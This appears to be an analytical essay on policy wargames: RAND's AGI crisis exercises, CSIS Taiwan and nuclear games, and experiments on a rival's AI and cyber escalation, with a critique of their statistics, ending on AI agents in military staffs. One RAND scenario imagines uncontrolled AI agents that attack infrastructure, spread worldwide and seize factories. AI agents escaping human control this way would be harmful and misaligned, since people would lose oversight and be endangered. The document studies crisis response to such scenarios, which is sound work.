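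AI researchers took part throughout, and Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without them. The researchers questioned whether the systems in the exercise were realistic. The policy experts couldn't tell which were realistic, and distrusted them instead because they were hard to understand. The general finding about trust therefore comes from an unusual mix of people, since a real president's advisers might not include anyone who knew what to ask about such systems.

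The Institute for Security and Technology held a larger event on April 10, 2025, with more than 60 officials, technical experts and others. According to its *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), groups discussed four imagined worlds that differed in the amount of AI, the rules governing it and the degree of human control. Comparing worlds can keep a discussion from settling on one future too early. But these worlds differed in several ways at once, so if one seemed safer, participants couldn't tell whether human control or something else was the reason.

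### One crisis, four groups

RAND has gone further in repeating the same exercise. Its "Day After AGI" series concerns crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND loosely describes as AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with different participants. A run lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so busy people can take part.

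The participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first move, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knows who did it. In the second move, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. In each move, the group has to recommend a response to the president.

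The groups were quite different. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere made up 12 of the 14 participants in the first run. The fourth had 11 participants, all of them current or former government officials. Some concerns nevertheless came up in every run:

- who was behind the attack, and whether more attacks would follow
- how to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them
- how to reach China through a back channel if an AI agent was loose

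Only two groups discussed how the public would react, and only one pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks that everyone's plans depended on.

Repetition helped to separate the concerns of one group from those shared by many kinds of people. If RAND had run only the third exercise, whose participants were mostly junior analysts, it couldn't have known whether former officials worried about different things. But how often a concern comes up is a poor measure of its importance. Only one group raised the problem of communication, yet this may be one of the most valuable results, because a government that can't communicate can't carry out any of its other plans.

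The groups may also have agreed because they all read the same scenario. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and asked each group how to respond to the uncertainty, so every group could be expected to mention attribution. The runs also showed why attribution mattered so much. Participants wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if China was responsible, but they wanted China's rapid help if the attacker was a rogue AI agent, and they could hardly do both at once.

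Smith and colleagues made small changes between the four runs to sharpen the discussion, so the runs weren't exact repeats. They are considering giving future groups a way to identify the attacker quickly. If those groups still couldn't agree on a response, investing in better attribution would seem less urgent than the first four groups believed.

The series has grown quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND and its partners have also used the format in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Running exercises with more groups makes it easier to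 see which worries are common, but participants can only judge the crisis that the organisers have written, and their discussions are not evidence that it is likely to happen.

### An invasion of Taiwan, 24 times

CSIS's war games about Taiwan contain very little AI, but they show how much more an organiser can learn from repeating a game when it has detailed rules. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran a war game of a 2026 Chinese invasion of the island 24 times. Three runs used the base scenario, which consisted of the assumptions they considered most likely. The other 21 each used at least one less likely assumption.

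Each turn covers three and a half days. On the main map, hexagons about 600 kilometres across hold counters for squadrons of 24 fighters or 12 bombers, groups of warships and squadrons of four submarines. Ground fighting takes place on a separate map of Taiwan with 30-kilometre hexagons. Players typically completed six turns, or three weeks of war. To save time, the organisers calculated China's opening bombardment in advance. The bombardment destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force in every run.

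The organisers resolve most combat with dice and tables. In one worked example, China fires 100 missiles at two US destroyers and a cruiser. The organisers roll a 20-sided die for each batch of 25 missiles and look up how many get past the defences. Three missiles get through and each hits a different ship, which puts the whole group out of action. Cancian and colleagues note that the example uses optimistic assumptions about the defence.

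They took their numbers from past wars and published data on weapons, and they explain why they didn't adopt the Operational Wargame System, which MCU's Tim Barrick helped to design. In one game that uses it, an American F-35 fighter and a Chinese J-20 each have a 50 percent chance of destroying the other when they attack. In most past wars, air forces lost less than 1 percent of their aircraft per sortie (one flight by one aircraft), and in the Battle of Britain they lost about 2 percent. Barrick's game is meant to teach officers how to combine different kinds of forces, and it can do that even with high losses, but the losses would matter a great deal to someone using it to work out how many fighters the United States needs.

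In the base scenario, China failed to take Taiwan. Two of the three runs ended quickly, with Chinese troops out of supplies within ten days. In the third, China captured the port of Tainan, but US air strikes kept it from using the port, and the organisers scored the result as a stalemate that was going against China. In every run, at least 90 percent of the Chinese landing fleet was sunk or put out of action.

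The defenders usually won across the full set of runs too, but with heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and together with its allies it lost hundreds of aircraft. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* (2023) puts troop losses in the base scenario at 3,200 for the United States and 10,000 for China. About 90 percent of the US aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground. One missile that scatters small bombs can destroy several aircraft parked in the open, whereas hardened shelters force the attacker to target each aircraft separately.

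Cancian and colleagues conclude that a successful defence has four conditions. Taiwan must resist, the United States must join the fighting within days, US aircraft must be able to use bases in Japan, and the United States must have enough air-launched long-range anti-ship missiles. Bombers with these missiles could attack the invasion fleet from outside China's defences. Cancian and colleagues therefore make them the top priority for purchases, and consider hypersonic missiles a niche weapon because they cost too much to buy in large numbers.

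Cancian and colleagues recommend capping the number of the Marine Corps' new Marine Littoral Regiments, which are meant to fight from small temporary bases. The regiments had some value in the game, but political and operational difficulties limited their use. MCU has used its own games to help develop the concept behind these units, so an unfavourable result from outside the service is particularly useful.

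The game offers much less evidence about uncrewed systems and AI. Its rules allowed only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had concrete plans to field, so the organisers excluded some of the new systems that players proposed. The study's summary recommends more submarines "and other undersea platforms", but the submarines that did so much damage to the Chinese fleet in the game had crews. Its list of priorities for weapons doesn't mention aerial drones. Leaving out speculative systems was reasonable for a war set in 2026, but it means the study can't show whether they would have changed the result.

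### Changing one assumption at a time

The 21 other runs were a *sensitivity test*, a check on how much a result depends on what the organisers assumed. In the simplest version, they play the game with the most likely assumptions, change one of them and play again. If the result stays much the same, that assumption probably doesn't matter much. If the result changes, it deserves more research. These are some of the assumptions that CSIS varied:

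| Subject | Base scenario | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| US entry into the war | Immediate | Two weeks later, or never |
| US bases in Japan | Available | Unavailable because Japan is neutral |
| Taiwan's forces | React at once | Paralysed for the first four days |
| US strikes on mainland China | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Chinese skill at landings | Equal to that of the US in the Second World War | Lower |
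| JASSM-ER, a US air-launched missile | Can hit ships | Can hit only fixed targets on land |
| Missile defences on ships | Work as published sources suggest | Work poorly |
| Aircraft shelters in Japan | As already planned | 400 more |

The row on ship defences shows how much one number can matter. In the base scenario, each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of stopping an incoming missile, and ships fire two at each missile. Both miss with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. Ships also have other defences, so only about 6 or 7 percent of missiles hit. In real wars since 1967, 27 percent of missiles fired at ships that were alert and defending themselves hit, so the alternative assumption is 25 percent. Lowering each interceptor's chance of success from 70 to 50 percent would have a similar effect, because both would then miss 25 percent of the time. The alternative assumption hurts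 China more than the United States, since China has far more ships exposed to attack.

After several runs, the organisers noticed that the outcome depended heavily on whether the JASSM-ER missile could hit moving ships. The United States will have large numbers of these missiles. Even if they aren't very accurate against ships, China has to use up interceptors on them, so more of the specialised anti-ship missiles get through. Someone in the US Air Force ought to know whether the JASSM-ER can hit moving ships, but the public sources were unclear, so the organisers added the question to their list of assumptions to vary.

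CSIS changed several assumptions at once in most runs. It had identified 25 assumptions, and if each has two possible values, trying every combination would take 2²⁵ runs, or about 33.5 million. Cancian and colleagues give this number as their reason for changing several at once. But testing the assumptions one at a time would have taken only 26 runs, one for the base scenario and one for each change.

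A better argument for combining changes is that their effects can interact. The United States might manage with either the JASSM-ER missile or the use of its bases in Japan, but lose if it had neither. Testing one change at a time would miss this. But when a run with three changes goes badly, the organisers have to judge which one was responsible.

Comparisons between runs also have to allow for luck and the players' choices. One of the three base runs ended in a stalemate that was going against China, so if a run with a changed assumption ends the same way, the change may have had no effect. In one early run, a Chinese commander tried to defend the mainland coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. Anyone who had seen only that run would have thought Taiwan was easy to defend. In another case, two runs had the same assumptions except for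 the competence of Taiwan's ground forces, but one group of players fired its missiles as fast as possible and the other saved them, for reasons unrelated to Taiwan's army.

According to the study's summary, the same rules applied in every run, but a later chapter describes slight changes to the game. For example, players with experience in the Pacific pointed out that the United States always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so the organisers adjusted the starting forces. This made the game more accurate but the early runs slightly harder to compare with the later ones. Some players also took part regularly and learned from one run to the next.

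### From invasion to blockade and nuclear war

In *Lights Out?*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2025) dropped their earlier assumption that China would invade Taiwan and instead played a Chinese blockade 26 times. In 21 games, they fixed in advance how far each side would escalate. China might only board merchant ships, for example, or it might attack Taiwanese, Japanese and American forces. In the other five, which they call "free-play" games, the players decided for themselves.

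Fixed levels let the organisers study a convoy battle that cautious players might never start, while free play shows whether people who can stay at a low level do so. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that teams on both sides were largely reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. At the higher levels, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China often lost more. Five games are too few to estimate how often a blockade would lead to war, but they suggest that both sides' reluctance isn't enough to prevent it.

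The study also found that energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. Electricity production might fall to 20 percent of its earlier level, which would stop all manufacturing, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025). This figure probably depends more on data about fuel stocks and power stations than on the players' actions. The same researchers make this distinction in their invasion study. They note, for example, that a calculation, not the war game, showed that Chinese missiles could cover the parking areas of every military airfield in Japan.

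Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* describes 15 runs of a version of the invasion game that added nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. This makes the earlier result look considerably less reassuring, because sinking the landing fleet quickly is the best way to win the original game but is also likely to create that pressure in the nuclear version.

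### Objections and replies

The researchers who ran the Taiwan games had no secret data. Cancian and colleagues respond to this objection that public sources are now very good and that secret data can be badly wrong. Classified tests projected that one version of the Sidewinder missile would hit 92 percent of the time, but it hit 13 percent of the time when the US Air Force used it in combat in Vietnam. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding such mistakes.

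This reply is strong as far as it goes, but they also argue that classified data wouldn't change the game's outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with their findings about the JASSM-ER. They say the missile's ability to hit ships would make a large difference, and that public sources don't settle whether it can. Classified test results might well settle it. It is more defensible to say that a public game can identify which secrets matter, and that officials with access to them can then check the result.

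Other objections concern the scenario. The invasion game begins with China already committed to war, as in the designs that Jensen and his CSIS colleagues criticise for always leading to war. Cancian and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether an invasion would succeed, not whether it would happen, and the opening is fair for that question. Their treatment of Taiwan's will to fight is a bigger problem. They assumed strong resistance in every run, because there would be no war to play if Taiwan surrendered. They are open about this, but newspaper readers who learn that China "would lose" may not realise that the game assumed Taiwan would resist strongly.

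A full campaign would take months, but most runs stopped after about three weeks of simulated fighting. The organisers, rather than the dice, then decided who won by judging where the war was heading. They explain that the air and sea fighting is most intense in those weeks, and that China's prospects then depend mainly on whether it holds usable ports and airfields. Their scoring rules state these criteria, so another researcher could look at the same final position and disagree. The game shows little of the heaviest ground fighting, which would come later.

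### Mechanisms without odds

A game without a control group is most useful for finding a *mechanism*, a chain of events by which one thing could lead to another. For example, if a Russia player wants to attack long-range missiles early because they could reach nuclear forces, planners can examine that reasoning without knowing how many other players would share it. They can also use data on missiles and airfields to check the explanation for why so many aircraft are destroyed on the ground.

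How often an outcome occurs is much harder to interpret. China didn't win any of the three base runs, but even if it won half of all games played under those assumptions, three runs without a Chinese victory would happen one time in eight. Playing the base scenario a hundred times would reduce this uncertainty, but the result would still apply only to a war that starts as the organisers assumed and follows their rules. The share of victories across all 24 runs is even less useful as a forecast, because it depends on how many pessimistic and optimistic scenarios the organisers chose to play.

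Cancian and colleagues use the runs to judge which assumptions matter most. They don't present the losses in their games as statistical projections or claim to have proved what caused each result. To establish a cause, they would need many more teams and random assignment.

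## A randomised experiment on a rival's AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, the CSIS study that set Green State against Purple State, had a control group, which the Taiwan games lacked. Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias ran it in early 2023 to find out whether a rival's AI makes a crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous. Many analysts had warned that it would, for example through "flash wars" that machines start before people can intervene. CSIS points out that these warnings rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games, and that nobody had tested them.

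The study consisted of two tabletop exercises with 29 players in all, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played the leaders of Green State, which has a treaty with a small country, Orange State. Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival, disputes Orange's waters. Everyone received the same account of the crisis, the same military balance and the same goal of deterring Purple without starting a wider war.

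The organisers randomly assigned players to an informed or an uninformed group and put the groups in separate rooms. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed between them. The informed group read that Green knew what AI Purple had and that the two sides were about equal. The uninformed group knew that Purple used AI but not how far it had built AI into its decisions.

The game was 1.5-sided, and Purple followed a script that had it escalate whatever Green did. In round one, each player picked three responses to the crisis from the menu of 24, which the organisers had graded from 1 (mildest) to 6. In round two, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange State with cruise missiles, killing about 20 Orange troops and four Green advisers. Players then recommended a military response, named the layer of Purple's battle network they wanted to hit, and rated the risk of nuclear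 escalation. In round three, Purple attacked Green itself, striking its intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber airfields and submarine ports with conventional weapons. It also threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back.

### What the players did

The published account reports six statistical comparisons between the groups:

| Round | What CSIS compared | Difference between the groups |
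|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses | Not significant |
| 1 | How escalatory the responses were | Not significant |
| 2 and 3 | Layer of the battle network to attack | Not significant |
| 2 | Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | Not significant |
| 3 | Perceived risk of nuclear escalation | Not significant |
| 3 | Strength of the conventional military response | Significantly stronger when Purple's AI was unknown |

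Both groups spent much of round one on diplomacy and on sending more reconnaissance to the region. The informed players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake the extra reconnaissance for preparations to attack, but sent it anyway. CSIS considers this danger modest, because wars are rare and software trained on past deployments would usually treat more reconnaissance as routine. But that depends on how Purple built the software. A government that fears a surprise attack may well set its warning system to raise the alarm on weak evidence, preferring false alarms to missing a real attack.

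In round one, 36 percent of the informed players (14) chose a response at level 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 60 percent of the uninformed players (23). The mildest responses were more common among informed players, 10 of whom chose them, compared with 4 uninformed players. CSIS's explanation is that informed players trusted Purple's systems to notice a weak signal, while uninformed players used firmer signals to probe what Purple could do.

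The groups didn't choose significantly different targets, but they gave different reasons for their choices. Informed players wanted to confuse the software that advises Purple's leaders, which might slow the crisis down. They were wary of hitting data centres, because these often share a site with civilian power and telecommunications. Uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons, because they could be sure what that would achieve. Some also pointed out that cutting Purple's communications could leave its AI working from old data and giving its leaders worse advice.

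In round three, the informed players chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. The uninformed players struck harder, but still without nuclear weapons. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a heavy strike now to persuade Purple to stop.

### Knowledge of AI is not the same as AI

CSIS concludes that "varying levels" of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The experiment can't support either statement, because all 29 players faced the same scripted rival, Purple State, and the groups differed only in what they knew about it. To learn whether the level of AI matters, the organisers would have had to tell some players that Purple had hardly any AI and others that it had a great deal. CSIS asks for this in its list of improvements, with treatments such as "no AI" and "more AI", which is hard to reconcile with its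 headline finding.

The treatment also combined two kinds of information. Informed players knew about Purple's AI and knew that it was no better than their own, while uninformed players may have imagined that Purple was far ahead. If the uninformed players hit harder in round three, the cause could have been uncertainty itself or a fear of being outclassed. The difference matters because more intelligence would reduce uncertainty but wouldn't reassure a country that really was behind.

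Most of the dangers in the wider debate couldn't have shown up in this game. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the main ones as miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of points at which people can stop an escalation. All of these require a machine that acts, and the game had none, so the result is not evidence for or against flash wars.

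The scripted opponent also limits what can be concluded from round three. The uninformed players' heavier strikes might have frightened Purple into stopping, as they hoped, or provoked the nuclear attack it had threatened. The game couldn't show which, because it ended there and Purple couldn't have reacted anyway. The result therefore shows what people chose, but not whether their choice made the crisis more dangerous.

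### How much can 29 players show?

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there was no difference. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. With 14 players in one group and 15 in the other, a standard comparison of averages has 80 percent power only if the true effect is at least slightly more than one standard deviation.

Players rated nuclear risk from 1 to 6, where 3 meant conventional strikes on nuclear forces and 4 meant a limited nuclear attack. If individual answers typically fell about one point from the average, the study would reliably detect only a difference of about a full point between groups, such as one group expecting, on average, conventional strikes on nuclear forces and the other expecting a limited nuclear attack. If uncertainty about AI raised the average by half a point, which seems like plenty to worry about, the study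 would miss the increase about three times out of four.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the 29 players as separate observations when the players had discussed the crisis in their rooms. If both exercises split their players the same way, there were four rooms of about seven people. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of players by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per room and ρ measures how alike their answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). With m = 7 and a mild resemblance of ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.2, so the 29 players provide as much information as about 13 independent ones.

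This matters most for the one significant result. Suppose each room was equally likely to settle on a measured or an aggressive response, whatever its briefing. There would still be a one in sixteen chance that both uninformed rooms turned out aggressive and both informed rooms measured. An analyst who counted individual players would then see about 15 aggressive players against about 14 measured ones and report an overwhelming effect. The real groups probably didn't divide so cleanly, but counting individuals exaggerates the strength of the evidence in the same way.

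Running six tests also raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5 percent level, a test produces a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect. For six independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The six tests here weren't independent, because the same people supplied all the answers, so the true figure could be lower or slightly higher, but it can't exceed 30 percent. Players also chose a military response in round two, but the account gives no comparison of its strength. If CSIS made that comparison too, there were seven tests, and the figure for independent tests rises to 30 percent.

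A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which would require the round-three result to be significant at about the 0.8 percent level. The main text of the study doesn't mention a correction. I wouldn't dismiss the result for that, because it points in the same direction as the round-one pattern and the players gave a coherent reason for it. But the pattern and the reason both came from the same few groups of players, so they add less support than they seem to.

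The round-one pattern is also uncertain because about ten choices are missing from the figures. If 14 choices are 36 percent of one group's total and 23 are 60 percent of the other's, the groups made about 39 and 38 choices, or 77 in all. But 29 players with three choices each should have made 87, and the account doesn't explain the difference. If the groups had 14 and 15 players and the missing choices all went against the pattern, the shares would be about 40 and 51 percent, and the gap would shrink from 24 percentage points to 11.

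CSIS's overall test found no significant difference in escalation levels, and it is a better guide than the gap at level 3 (36 against 60 percent). That gap has a p-value of about 0.03 if the 77 choices are independent, but they probably aren't, because each player made three of them, during or after a discussion. Level 3 is also only one of six levels where a gap could have appeared. The pattern is a reasonable hypothesis to test in another experiment.

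CSIS also reports that players in both groups preferred to combine different kinds of pressure. Random picks from this menu would nearly always mix at least two kinds, so the fairer test is how many players used three. CSIS says that more than 60 percent used "multiple" instruments, which presumably means three, because no player used only one kind. Random picking would produce three kinds 43 percent of the time, so the result is some evidence of a real preference for mixing, but much weaker evidence than it first appears.

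CSIS also acknowledges that the number of observations was small and that differences in age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results. Random assignment evens out such differences over many players, but not reliably over 29. If ten of them had worked on nuclear policy, for instance, chance alone would put at least seven of those ten in the same group about one time in four. CSIS wants more players from outside the United States, and members of the public to compare with the experts, who "tend to get things wrong".

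### Corcyra, the game behind the game

CSIS adapted its design from Corcyra, an earlier tabletop exercise about competition and cyber operations. Corcyra is almost certainly the Green–Purple game with 400 participants that Valeriano and Jensen describe in *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*. That game had the same four kinds of response and the same rule of three choices. More than half of its participants were students of international relations, and 100 served in the military, most commonly as majors.

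The organisers of the cyber game varied two things. Half of the participants could respond with cyber operations, and half believed that Purple had already used them. This made four groups of 100. Participants first said whether they wanted to de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate:

| Group | De-escalate | Proportional | Escalate | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber options, rival used cyber | 41 | 51 | 5 | 3 |
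| No cyber options, rival used cyber | 44 | 46 | 3 | 7 |
| Cyber options, rival did not | 57 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| No cyber options, rival did not | 28 | 67 | 5 | 0 |

Valeriano and Jensen see cyber operations as an "off-ramp" from war. When Purple hadn't used cyber operations, having them available raised the number of people who wanted to de-escalate from 28 to 57. When Purple had used them, having them available made little difference (41 against 44). Cyber options changed the balance between de-escalation and a proportional response, but they didn't reduce the number who wanted to escalate, which was 12 out of 200 with them and 8 out of 200 without.

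Their other measure adds up how escalatory each person's chosen responses were. Of the 200 people with cyber options, 59 scored above the average, compared with 89 of the 200 without. This result fits the off-ramp idea better, but it depends on the organisers' scoring. They gave each cyber option the same escalation level as a conventional counterpart, and a real adversary may not agree that using up an old exploit in its network is as mild as they assumed.

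Jensen and Valeriano ran a much larger follow-up, reported in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019). They presented a Green–Purple crisis to about 3,000 people in the United States, Russia and Israel, with the same four treatments. About 46 percent of those with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with about 45 percent of those without. Among Americans, the share was between 37 and 41 percent in all four groups. The doubling in the game had appeared when the rival hadn't used cyber operations. In the same comparison here, cyber options raised the share who wanted to de-escalate by about 8 percentage points in Russia and 2 in the United States, and lowered it by 4 in Israel.

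Most of the effect therefore disappeared in the larger sample. That could be because the game's participants had better training, because a live session made the options more vivid than a survey did, or because the game's 29-point gap was partly luck. The survey supports the modest claim that cyber options needn't make people more aggressive, but gives little support to the claim that they calm people down. The Atlantic Council brief still calls them a "valuable escalatory offramp".

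The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the US government, makes a similar objection to the brief's conclusions. It calls the claims about de-escalation extrapolations, because the research wasn't designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. I think this is right, and it applies to the AI study too. Someone who picks a cyber operation because it seems mild is showing a preference. Whether the operation calms the crisis depends on how the other country responds, and none of these designs included a country that could respond.

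The cyber results also suggest a more mundane reason why the AI study found so little in round one. Only 20 of the 400 participants in the game wanted to escalate, and in the survey the share ranged from about 6 percent in Israel to 16 percent in Russia. If hardly anyone wants to escalate on first hearing of a crisis, a new technology can make only a few people more cautious, and an experiment needs a large sample to detect that effect. It would have been easier to detect in round three, when Green was under direct attack.

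### What 115 teams could show

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a larger, related experiment on what happens in a crisis when leaders can hack a rival's nuclear command, control and communications, or fear that the rival can hack theirs. It involved 580 people in 115 teams, who played between 2018 and 2020, online and in places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 71 percent were American.

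Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", with roles such as head of state and defence minister. Its rival, "Other State", had equal forces and was stirring up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more intense scenario, Other State had invaded and was preparing its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan and chose any of 16 actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack, and each player then filled in a survey. There was no opponent and no adjudication, so every team faced the same situation.

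The organisers randomly gave some teams a cyber *exploit*, a way to cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others had a *vulnerability*, which meant Other State could do the same to them. The rest had both or neither. The briefing said the attack had a high probability of success but nobody knew how long its effect would last. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one would probably be, so that if it still had no effect, they could be fairly confident that weaker ones wouldn't either. The CSIS study, by contrast, tested only a subtle difference in an intelligence estimate, and then treated the lack of an effect as reassuring.

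| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the milder scenario | Nuclear attack in the more intense scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% of 27 teams | 21% of 24 teams |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% of 30 | 11% of 26 |
| Vulnerability only | 28% of 30 | 0% of 23 |
| Neither | 28% of 28 | 0% of 24 |

No team that had only the vulnerability launched a nuclear attack, although many theorists had expected leaders who feared losing their nuclear forces to use them while they still could. Many players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious, often because they doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that used nuclear weapons all had the exploit.

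The percentages correspond to about eight nuclear attacks, all among the 50 teams with an exploit and none among the 47 without. If the exploit made no difference, random assignment would put all eight in the same group only about six times in a thousand. The result is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for several other tests. It is also more trustworthy than a result of the same strength from CSIS's exercises, because the analysis counts teams, so a room that follows one forceful player counts only once.

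But 115 teams is still a small sample. In the milder scenario, about 39 percent of the teams with an exploit put nuclear forces on alert, compared with 28 percent of the others. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. With this many teams, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the alert rate only if the rate rose from 28 to about 53 percent. So I would rely on the finding about nuclear attacks and treat the one about alerts in the milder scenario as suggestive.

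In the online version of the larger game, 97.5 percent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 percent of people who read the same material in a survey. Games hold people's attention, which helps when the treatment is a few lines in a packet. However, 59 percent of players thought of a particular real country while playing, even though the names were invented. Their examples varied, from Russia and Crimea to India and Pakistan, so they weren't all thinking of the same crisis.

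### Confidence and uncertainty

Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence. In the intense scenario, 82 percent of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. Many combined it with air strikes or special forces raids on Other State's nuclear weapons. Of the 43 teams whose written plans described trying to disarm Other State, only four planned to do it without a cyber attack.

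I'm not sure that all of this was overconfidence. The briefing told these teams that the exploit would probably work, and it was reasonable to believe it. Better evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans for the intense scenario, with no information about whether it could work. Some teams with a vulnerability also planned to patch it, although the briefing said that nobody knew how. Players seem to have believed before the game began that their own hacking would work and that they could fix whatever an opponent might exploit.

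In the CSIS game, players who knew less about the rival's AI struck harder, while in the cyber game players were more restrained when uncertain and more aggressive when confident. Both results could be true, because the uncertainty concerned different things. A cabinet that doubts whether its own missiles will launch has a good reason not to start a nuclear war, but one that can't tell what the rival's software will do still trusts its own weapons, and may use them on targets it understands. Together, the results suggest that "uncertainty about technology" is too broad to be a useful treatment, and that experimenters have to specify whose technology it is and what the players are unsure about.

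They also differ on whether people would hand decisions to machines. CSIS thinks it unlikely that senior leaders would leave all their decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, and its players discussed the crisis on that basis. In the cyber game, some teams with a vulnerability planned something close to this. They wanted to automate nuclear retaliation or let lower-level commanders launch, so that hacking the command system couldn't disarm them. One team proposed to announce "dead hand orders", under which its forces would retaliate even if its leaders were cut off.

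Schneider and colleagues don't report how many teams made such plans, so we know how this could happen but not how likely it is. This possibility is still a serious objection to the reassuring reading of the CSIS game, because the CSIS players never had to choose whether to automate anything. Horowitz argues that countries more confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems. These teams fit that argument well, because they had just learned that their ability to retaliate might fail.

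Schneider has since run another series of experimental games that is closer to the CSIS question. *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* varied the structure of early-warning networks in one set of treatments and cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear platforms in another. Like the CSIS game, it scripted the opponent, but it used teams of three to five.

### What a repeat would need

A better test of a rival's AI would use at least three briefings, in which Purple has almost no AI, a great deal of it, or an unknown amount. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80 percent power, it would need about 64 independent players for each briefing, or 192 in all. Recruiting that many would be difficult but possible. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* reports that in March 2022, three simulations about the war in Ukraine drew over 60 players with at least ten years' experience, so recruiting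 192 would take about three efforts of that size.

If those players sat in rooms of seven and influenced one another as mildly as in the earlier calculation, the organisers would need about 420 of them. Asking each player for a private answer before anyone speaks would take a few minutes and bring the number back to 192 for the first round. This wouldn't work for later rounds, because the players would already have heard each other's arguments, so the organisers would have to recruit more teams or let people play alone.

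## Trials of AI inside a military staff

The players in *Algorithmic Stability* read about a rival's AI but had none of their own. Other trials have given AI to a military *staff*, the officers who gather information for a commander, prepare plans and turn the commander's decision into orders. American and NATO staffs divide this work into numbered sections. For example, section 2 handles intelligence, section 3 runs current operations, section 4 arranges supplies and section 5 plans further ahead.

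When a staff receives a mission, it first works out what the mission requires, a step called mission analysis. It then drafts several *courses of action*, or rough alternative plans. The officers test each one by talking through what their own side would do, how the enemy would react and how their side would then respond. Finally, they compare the plans and recommend one.

Officers have tried using language models for most of these steps, including summarising intelligence, answering questions about doctrine, drafting courses of action and judging how those would turn out. The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* argues that AI agents could save hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle, partly by drafting orders. A planner at US Forces Japan who used language models in real campaign planning wrote in War on the Rocks that they made it much quicker to produce and revise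 a coherent draft, but couldn't settle which of several competing goals should come first.

### Three designs for a smaller headquarters

In the July 2025 CSIS study *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations: Rethinking the Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argued for changing the military staff because its structure, inherited from Napoleon's army, is too large and slow for a war in which AI agents cut planning from days to minutes. Large headquarters are also easy to find. Jensen's popular account of the study, Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much* (2025), includes an image of a brigade's electronic emissions in which the command posts appear bright red.

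They propose three replacements, each based on the work of a sociologist. The *Networked Staff* keeps the familiar sections but shrinks them and gives each one an AI agent. The intelligence officers and their agent might work out what the enemy could do next. The agent for artillery and missiles would then use this to suggest targets and check them against the ammunition available. People review the results, which could slow the staff down, and the design is vulnerable to broken links between agents.

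In the *Relational Staff*, clusters of agents produce complete plans in seconds, and a commander or a few senior officers choose between them. One cluster could plan a defence in depth while another plans an early attack on the enemy's preparations. This design needs the fewest people, but it depends heavily on their judgement, and an enemy could try to kill, blackmail or deceive them.

The *Adaptive Staff* revises its plan continually. Officers draft a plan with a planning agent, and other agents check it against supplies, the readiness of units and the enemy's likely routes. These agents send corrections back to the planning agent, so the commander always has an updated version. The risk is that everyone keeps waiting for the next update or gets more updates than they can handle.

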